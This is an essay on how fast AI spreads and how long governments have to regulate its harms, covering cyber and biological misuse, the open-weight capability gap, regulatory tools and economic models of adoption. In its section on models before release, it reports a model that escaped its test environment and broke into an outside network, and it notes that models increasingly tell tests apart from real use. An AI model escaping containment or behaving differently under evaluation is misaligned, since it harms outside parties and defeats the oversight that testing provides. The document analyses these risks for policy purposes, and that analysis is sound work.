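Caution also slows only the users who would face consequences for a mistake. A hospital may wait years for a tool that is right 99% of the time, but a fraudster can make money with one that fails 90% of the time.

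## Harms that do not depend on wide adoption

The argument that slow adoption leaves time to regulate depends on a technology doing more harm as it spreads. Road deaths and job losses fit this pattern well, but fraud and attacks on power grids fit it less well. A few people with a good AI tool can cheat thousands of victims who never use AI themselves, and one user may be enough for a grid attack.

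### One in a million

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events from an AI system to its effects. Somebody develops a capability, it becomes available, and a person uses it dangerously. An initial harm follows, such as a criminal getting into an arms manufacturer's files, and then a wider impact, such as a hostile state copying a weapon from them. A single use accounts for the whole impact in this example, whereas job losses add up over a great many uses that each have a small impact.

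A harm proportional to use is easier to regulate because regulators can estimate its rate from early cases. Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes in 271 million driverless miles, so a regulator can expect roughly 680 in a billion miles if the driving stays the same. Society also has time to adapt, as Bernardi and colleagues illustrate with pedestrian collisions and smoking in Britain, both of which rose for years and then fell.

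If one person in a million would use a tool to attack others, a hundred million users would include about 100 such people. With N users and a rate p, the chance of at least one such person is about 1 - exp(-N·p). The last column below assumes that a billion people will eventually use the tool.

| Users | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one | Share of eventual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01% |
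| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost certain | 10% |

On a logistic curve, adoption takes slightly longer to go from 0.1% to 10% than from 10% to 90%. If the tool takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users, its first attacker will probably appear about 21 years before it reaches 10%.

The expected number of attackers still grows in proportion to use, as the number of crashes does, but people will put up with fewer attacks than crashes. A country that lives with tens of thousands of road deaths a year may refuse to accept even one successful attack on its power grid. Its governance window for that risk then closes at around a million users, when the tool would barely show up in a survey.

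Early use also provides much less information about rare attacks than about crashes. If a million people have used the tool and none has attacked anyone, the true rate could still be three attackers per million users, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. A hundred million users would then include about 300 attackers.

The rate of one in a million is only an illustration, and real attackers are not a random sample of users. Somebody planning an attack would go looking for the tool and might be among the first to get it. But many would-be attackers are incompetent, and some could do the same damage without AI. What matters is how many attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed:

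extra successful attacks = N·p·(s1 - s0)

Here s0 is an attacker's chance of success without the tool and s1 is the chance with it. If 100 attackers each have a 1% chance and the tool raises it to 3%, two extra attacks succeed. If a new version raises the chance to 10%, nine extra attacks succeed. The harm more than quadruples with no new users, so measures of adoption would not show the change.

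In early 2026, at least 700 million people already used AI each week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If one in a million of them were an attacker, there would be 700 attackers.

### Attackers and defenders adopt at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion is slow, but they don't extend that argument to misuse. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker can do harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator.

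Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their forecast for jobs but is much more worried about AI's dangers. Those two positions are consistent, because the finding that most firms use AI in only a few business functions, or that it saves about 2% of working hours, is good evidence about employment but almost no evidence about what a hacker can do with the same model. They therefore base their view of misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

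Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Software makers have used the same tools to find and fix their own flaws, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major shopping sites and search engines in the internet's early years. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, because many of them are poorly defended now.

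Those organisations do have to adopt new defences before they can benefit from them. A hospital must choose a product, find the money and check that updating the computers that run its scanners doesn't break anything. The same slowness that gives workers time to adjust to AI therefore leaves hospitals exposed for longer. The example of the automated tools is most convincing for large software companies with security teams and least convincing for a small water company with 15-year-old software.

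### What sets the length of the buffer

When a few users can cause unacceptable harm, the governance window closes at about the time the capability becomes easy to get. Toner's adaptation buffer is therefore the better measure of the time available. Its length depends on when people learn that a capability is coming and when anyone who wants it can get it.

The second date tends to arrive quickly because matching any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

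A rule aimed at a fixed AI ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, has to cover more people each year. Toner illustrates this by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI has developed in this way, though nuclear technology has not.

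Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of openly available equivalents, so that the buffer ends later. If researchers get better at predicting dangerous capabilities, it can also start earlier, possibly before any model has them. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests suggested that their models were close to having that ability.

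The buffer is the sum of the two parts. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months and forecasters see a capability coming a year ahead, the buffer is 18 months. That is well short of the four years the microwave oven rule took, but it could be enough for defences that don't need a new law, such as fixing known software flaws.

The buffer can also disappear if, as Toner warns, somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Nobody could recall those models, so the capability would become widely available as soon as the technique did.

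### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks need almost no physical steps, and they provide the best evidence on how long such a buffer lasts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. It reports that the best open-weight model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for its successor, GLM-5.3.

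AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Once that time runs out, cost would not stop many attackers. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

The gap between closed and open-weight models could widen again. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and its comparison doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match them. An assessment by CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

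Even a model that trails the frontier can be dangerous. When programmers fix a security flaw in a browser, the corrected code is often public before the update reaches people's computers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The test harmed nobody, but Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and one person with a downloaded model and about $1,000 could attack those who have not yet received an update.

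The best models have quickly become better at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). They succeeded in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same result. Still, the advance took about eight months, less than the 12 to 16 months by which the EU postponed the main duties in its AI Act.

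It is harder to say how much damage has followed. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In October companies disclosed a rush of critical software flaws. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) treats October as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But disclosures are an ambiguous sign, because defenders who use AI to find flaws in their own software also add to the count. Lambert's best guess is that work to patch the internet has sped up out of public view.

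### Which attacks still need physical things

The table sorts several harms by how many people it takes to cause them and what those people need. The last column is a judgement about whether the slow spread of machines gives more time to govern the risk.

| Harm | People needed | Physical requirements | Does slow spread help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes by driverless cars | Many users | A car for each user | Yes |
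| Job losses to robots | Many employers | Robots in each workplace | Yes |
| Cyberattack | One or a few | A computer | No |
| Attack with a drone | One or a few | One drone | No, drones are already common |
| Hijacking other people's robots | One or a few | None for the attacker | Yes, it limits the damage |
| Biological attack | One or a few | Materials, equipment, practical skill | Hardly, one laboratory is enough |

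Humanoid robots are still rare enough that slow production reduces the risk of even deliberate misuse. Manufacturers have shipped a little over 50,000 since the start of 2025. If each had a different owner and one owner in a million were an attacker, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one owner was an attacker. In the lowest of the production scenarios given earlier, 1.7 million humanoids would be in use by the end of 2030, and that chance would exceed 80%. Factories made 16 million drones in 2025 alone, and under the same assumptions about 16 of their owners would be attackers.

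An attacker may not need to own a robot, because the network connection that lets a manufacturer update thousands of machines could also let an intruder change them. This is one of the few attacks by a single person whose reach would grow with the number of robots in use, so slow diffusion would limit the damage for the first years.

### Beginners in the laboratory

Biological misuse is the most important example of a harm that a few people could cause but that still requires physical resources. An attacker has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and have the practical skill to use both. AI can supply information, but researchers disagree about how far it can make up for missing skill.

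In early 2025, an OpenAI model outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). This suggested that such a model might help a beginner in a real laboratory, but nobody knew whether it would.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help novices do laboratory biology. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together model the work of producing a virus (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading LLMs, without some of the usual safety filters. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only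 group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise describes a positive but not statistically significant trend. A 1.4-fold increase matters when there are many attempts. If 100 attackers each had a 1% chance of success, it would raise the expected number of successes from 1 to 1.4.

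AI helped far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

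A later analysis for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND weakens that conclusion. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the Active Site participants' conversations and notes. They found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including on work that needed no manual skill, and that 2026 models no longer made the same mistakes. Some of the failures that looked like poor manual skill were therefore failures of the AI. The analysis can't show that those participants would have succeeded with better advice, since they might still have failed at a later step.

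AISI has reported results that conflict with those of Active Site's trial. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's internal studies found that novices with an LLM can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Active Site's trial is easier to check than an internal study because Active Site registered its plan in advance and published its full results. But the models it tested are now more than a year old, and AI has advanced considerably since then.

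Comparable laboratory results for newer models are scarce. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the AI developer's own laboratory trials of more capable models as at an early stage. An eight-week trial plus months of analysis takes about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the models being tested. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then, models with similar abilities were probably already available to download.

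Developers have had to decide on safeguards without good evidence of the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, but here clear evidence might not arrive until there is an attack.

Even if AI does little for practical skill, skill may not be much of a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Five of Active Site's participants completed the core tasks with only the internet, which supports this argument. However, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory with materials that somebody else had bought. The trial was designed to measure skill, so it does not show how hard it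 is to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention.

Automation could also weaken the barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the instruments. Its users need less practical skill than they would at a bench. But people built it, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed, and nobody has shown that it would let a novice do dangerous work. Such laboratories are physical AI, so they will probably spread slowly. While there are only a few, operators can check who is requesting which experiments, but one careless operator could undo that protection.

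### Before a model has any customers

A model that the public has never used can still cause harm. In July 2026 an AI model under test escaped its test environment and broke into an outside company's network, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which calls this the Hugging Face incident. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and so has an interest in dramatic examples, but the break-in it describes did not depend on the model having customers. The adaptation buffer gave no warning, because the company learned of the model's ability only when the model used it. Tests may also miss such abilities, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A law that takes effect only when a company sells or releases a model would not have applied to the July test.

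## What governments can do with the time

A government whose rules would come too late can slow a technology's spread or speed up its own response. It has more ways to do both with machines than with software, because officials can find and count machines and trace their manufacturers.

### Tools for machines

California updated its rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can now limit the size of a company's fleet and restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Emergency officials can also tell a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports.

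Setting up these powers took a year. Public comment began in April 2025, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, and the department then revised the text twice.

A limit on fleet size helps most when the regulator is slow. Suppose a fault causes one extra crash every 10 million miles, and 10,000 taxis each drive 125 miles a day. The fleet would have its first five extra crashes in about 40 days. If the regulator then needed 28 months to act, as in the Autopilot case, the total would reach about 110. A fleet of a million taxis would have more than 10,000 extra crashes. But a fleet can be too small to learn from, since 100 taxis would take 11 years to have the first five.

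| Tool | Effect on timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permits by place or fleet size | Lengthen the window by holding down use | Small fleets reveal rare faults slowly |
| Approval before sale | Lengthens the window by preventing use until a machine passes | Inspectors need a test that works |
| Registration | Shortens the response, because officials know who has the machines | Some owners won't register |
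| Recall | Shortens the response by reaching machines already in use | Owners may ignore it, or the repair may fail |
| Compulsory insurance | Slows the riskiest uses by making them expensive | Insurers need past claims to set a price |
| Control of scarce parts | Lengthens the window by limiting production | Manufacturers may find substitutes |

Requiring approval before sale can gain the most time, but only if the test is good. A weak test, like the steamboat inspections of 1838, lets dangerous machines through with official approval. Registration and recall work well together, because officials can use the register to see whom to contact and how many machines still need the repair.

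Bengio and colleagues list insurance among measures that could encourage companies to invest in safety. A company whose robots injure more people would pay higher premiums, so it would have a reason to hold back an unsafe machine even before any agency has written a rule. Insurers can price ordinary crashes because a few hundred million miles of driving are enough to estimate an injury rate, but they have no such record for an attack that hijacks a whole fleet.

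Governments could restrict exports of precision gearboxes, the scarcest parts in humanoid robots, but a country cut off from imports could probably build its own supply. Advanced chips are harder to copy. Toner thinks export controls on chips could limit how many groups can build the huge computing clusters that train the best models, but would be useless for stopping somebody from running eight chips in a basement.

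### Reporting and automatic triggers

Most of these tools work only if officials notice a problem. Liu proposes that large companies using robots, and the firms that install the robots, file regular reports in a standard format. Each report would list the robot system and its model version, the supplier and installer, the site, the tasks affected, the robots' operating hours, any important changes in how the work is organised, and workforce totals.

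Liu would then tie government action to these numbers. In a warehouse example, officials would open a review if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% within a year while worker hours in the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. They would also open one if a single platform controlled more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. Crossing a threshold could lead to advance notice for workers, retraining partly funded by the firm, or a faster competition review. Liu offers these thresholds as illustrations and has not tested them.

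Triggers are appealing because people argue about the response before the problem appears. Regulators took four and a half years to write the Remote ID rule for drones after Congress asked for it, and agreeing on a response in advance could avoid much of that kind of delay.

But choosing the thresholds is difficult. In a growing warehouse, robots could take over all the new work while worker hours stayed level, and no review would begin. A warehouse that lost a big customer while adding a few robots might trigger a review even if the lost business caused the fall in hours. Fixed thresholds also go out of date, as the American ozone duties did, so Liu wants governments to revise them. Until companies file reports, officials could use rougher indicators, such as spending on robots and layoff notices.

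Liu also wants model suppliers, robot makers, installers and users to have duties in proportion to what each controls. Records would link a change in a model to its effects at a particular site. Employers' contributions or charges on deployment would pay for wage insurance and retraining, so that workers could get help before formal job losses. Liu acknowledges that badly set charges could discourage the deployment of useful robots, and would put lighter duties on small experiments.

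### Tools for software

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Before making the weights public, developers can use staged release, giving the model to progressively larger groups and stopping if one finds a serious problem. They can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against later tampering as safeguards added after training, although the model may also miss some useful knowledge.

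Defenders benefit most from early access. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders use the newest models to find and fix security flaws faster than attackers can exploit them with older, public models. A large software company can fix many flaws before open-weight models catch up, but a hospital may not manage to install the fixes in time.

Organisations can also make many security upgrades without knowing which model an attacker will use. They can require a second proof of identity at login, divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, and keep backups offline.

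Biological attacks involve purchases that suppliers can check. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. One supplier that doesn't screen orders could be such a gap.

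*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing security policy on demonstrated capabilities, without waiting for deployment. This approach suits harms that a few users can cause, but it would not have prevented July's break-in by a model under test. Preventing that kind of accident requires rules about how companies run their tests.

### Limiting access or building resilience

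Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, favours strong government intervention to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from the public. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he argues that AI acquires abilities that even its developers do not foresee. He thinks such an abnormal technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan criticise him for leaving the details vague.

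Governments have good reason to want the power to hold back a model, because some attacks may come as a surprise. An electricity company can prepare for a predicted attack, but not easily for one nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues note that particular abilities can appear suddenly even while overall performance improves steadily. Holding back a model also requires action from only one company, whereas thousands of hospitals and utilities would have to strengthen their defences.

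Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the limits would have to become steadily more intrusive. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with a scarce material to track, and AI has no equivalent material. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, license developers and perhaps control what researchers publish. They point out that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

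The best argument for resilience is that it works against any attacker, whichever model they use. Limits on access to models could fail all at once if somebody found a much cheaper way to train them, and the damage would be worse in a country that had relied on those limits.

But they concede that limits may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience because it is bad at getting many agencies to cooperate. This weakens their case, since a well-run resilience programme may be no more likely than a well-run system of limits.

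Bernardi and colleagues recommend both "capability-modifying" measures and adaptation. Capability-modifying measures change which AI systems exist or who can use them. Adaptation comes later and can take the form of avoidance, defence or remedy. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance means making the attempt harder or punishment more likely. Defence means fixing flaws so that the attempt fails. Remedy means having backup power and practised repair crews, so that a successful attack does less damage.

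Each measure affects a different part of the earlier formula for extra attacks. If h is the damage from each successful attack, the expected extra damage is

damage = N·p·(s1 - s0)·h

Limits on access reduce N, the number of users. Avoidance reduces p, the share who attack. Defence reduces s1, their chance of success with AI, and remedy reduces h. Because these terms multiply, halving both N and h would cut the damage by three quarters.

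How much each measure achieves also depends on when it starts and how long it lasts. Suppose attackers would otherwise do the same damage every month for five years. A limit that kept out 90% of them for six months would prevent 9% of the total. Defences that took two years to install and then halved the damage would prevent 30%. If the limit lasted until the defences were installed, the two together would prevent 66%.

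Toner also supports short delays. When she presses people who favour tighter controls, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by only a year or two, so the two sides may disagree less about misuse than they seem to. She is much less confident that adaptation would work if AI systems escaped human control.

Adaptation also takes sustained work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep assessing risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. They note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

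### When waiting is worth the cost

Delay means that people go without the technology's benefits for longer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled when delay is worthwhile despite this loss. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. If the new one turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back.

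Waiting is useful because a period without disaster is good news. If μ is the chance that the technology is harmful, and λ is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology would reveal itself, then

μ/(1 - μ) = (starting odds)·exp(-λt)

In the paper's example, the chance that the technology is harmful (μ) starts at 20%. If it is, the harm would take 20 years to appear on average, so λ is 0.05 per year. μ falls to about 13% after ten years without harm, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. Sectors where the harm would be small should adopt the technology first, and the most dangerous sectors should wait.

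In simplified form, a sector should adopt when

extra output per year > μ·λ·η·L

Here η is the probability that the sector cannot go back, and L is the long-run loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. If every sector could go back immediately, η would be zero and there would be no reason to wait. This is another argument for recall powers and remote off-switches, because a robot that its maker can disable is less risky to adopt than one that a firm has rebuilt its factory around.

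The example assumes that half of the sectors could not return to the old technology and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6% a year, it should be phased in across all sectors over about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, the phase-in should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay matters less when the future benefits are large. Acemoglu and Lensman state in their 2024 abstract that this holds if the damage is large.

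Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation while everyone else suffers its effects. Governments could tax each use by the expected damage that the firm ignores, but the right tax would differ between sectors. A single tax cannot correct the order of adoption if the most dangerous uses are also the most attractive to firms. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until later. A permit system could do this for robots.

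*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) identifies another problem with taxes: regulators cannot see what developers believe about the risk. It recommends first deciding whether to release a system or test it in a restricted setting, then using any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

The most questionable assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that people learn about the harm equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that the harm appears only through use. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, the harm, if real, does damage of 3 per period, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. With nothing to learn, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance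 of harm was below one in three. If a full trial would show whether the harm was real and the government could then reverse adoption, the trial would be worthwhile if the chance of harm was below about 49%.

Gans also finds a reason for caution when adoption is irreversible. With the same numbers and a 30% chance of harm, the best level of adoption in the first period is about 59%, compared with 100% when adoption is reversible.

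Physical AI probably falls between these two models. Engineers can measure a robot's grip in a laboratory, but Waymo's testing did not reveal all the problems its cars had with closed freeway lanes. Gans's argument is weaker for rare, deliberate attacks, because people learn little about them from ordinary use until one happens.

Both models also treat the old technology as harmless, but human driving is dangerous. If Waymo's safety record held elsewhere, its cars would have about 3,100 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over a billion miles. If delaying a billion miles of the cars' driving for a year let regulators prevent a fifth of their remaining crashes, it would prevent about 136 crashes in each later billion miles. At a billion miles a year, the delay would take about 23 years to prevent as many crashes as it had added. Delay is easier to justify for a fault that could affect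 every car at once, because past crash rates are a poor guide to that danger.

### Rules that assume the wrong speed

Regulators have to write rules without knowing how fast a technology will spread. Bengio and colleagues report that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Diagnostic systems that match doctors in research often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. Regulators who assume fast spread may act too early and lock in an ineffective approach, while those who assume slow spread may protect people too little.

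Early growth gives some indication of which mistake is more likely. Starting from 1%, a technology that takes five years to go from 10% to 90% adoption will reach 2.4% after a year, while one that takes 20 years will reach only 1.2%. But if a response takes five years, waiting a year for this evidence before starting would mean that adoption in the fast case is 66% instead of 45% when people start obeying the rule. In the slow case it would be 3.6% instead of 2.9%. A regulator could avoid most of the delay by drafting rules while it collects the data and deciding later whether to impose them.

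*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises governments to plan security policy for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building testing facilities too early. It also recommends preparing support for workers before job losses appear. This reasoning is persuasive for preparations that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, but less persuasive for a ban on machines that might save lives.

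Technical thresholds can also become outdated quickly. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers a question, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than legislators expected.

### Countries that regulate at different speeds

If robots reach a cautious country five years after a bolder one, its officials can study injuries abroad before anyone at home has bought a robot. Restrictions can also have effects outside a regulator's borders, as California's freeway order did.

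But a permissive country can shorten the time other countries have to act. Its buyers' demand lets manufacturers produce more, which makes the machines cheaper everywhere. Bengio and colleagues add that firms may move to places with weaker rules, and that governments may hesitate to slow their own AI industry if rivals don't do the same. International agreements could reduce these pressures, but they can be slow to negotiate and can leave countries less room to try different rules.

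A country can still protect much of the time it has to govern machines by controlling which ones people import and operate. Liu would attach reporting duties mainly to selling or using robots in a country, wherever the company behind the AI model is based. A country has much less control over open-weight models, because once a developer anywhere releases one that can help attack hospitals, even hospitals in countries that banned its release are exposed.
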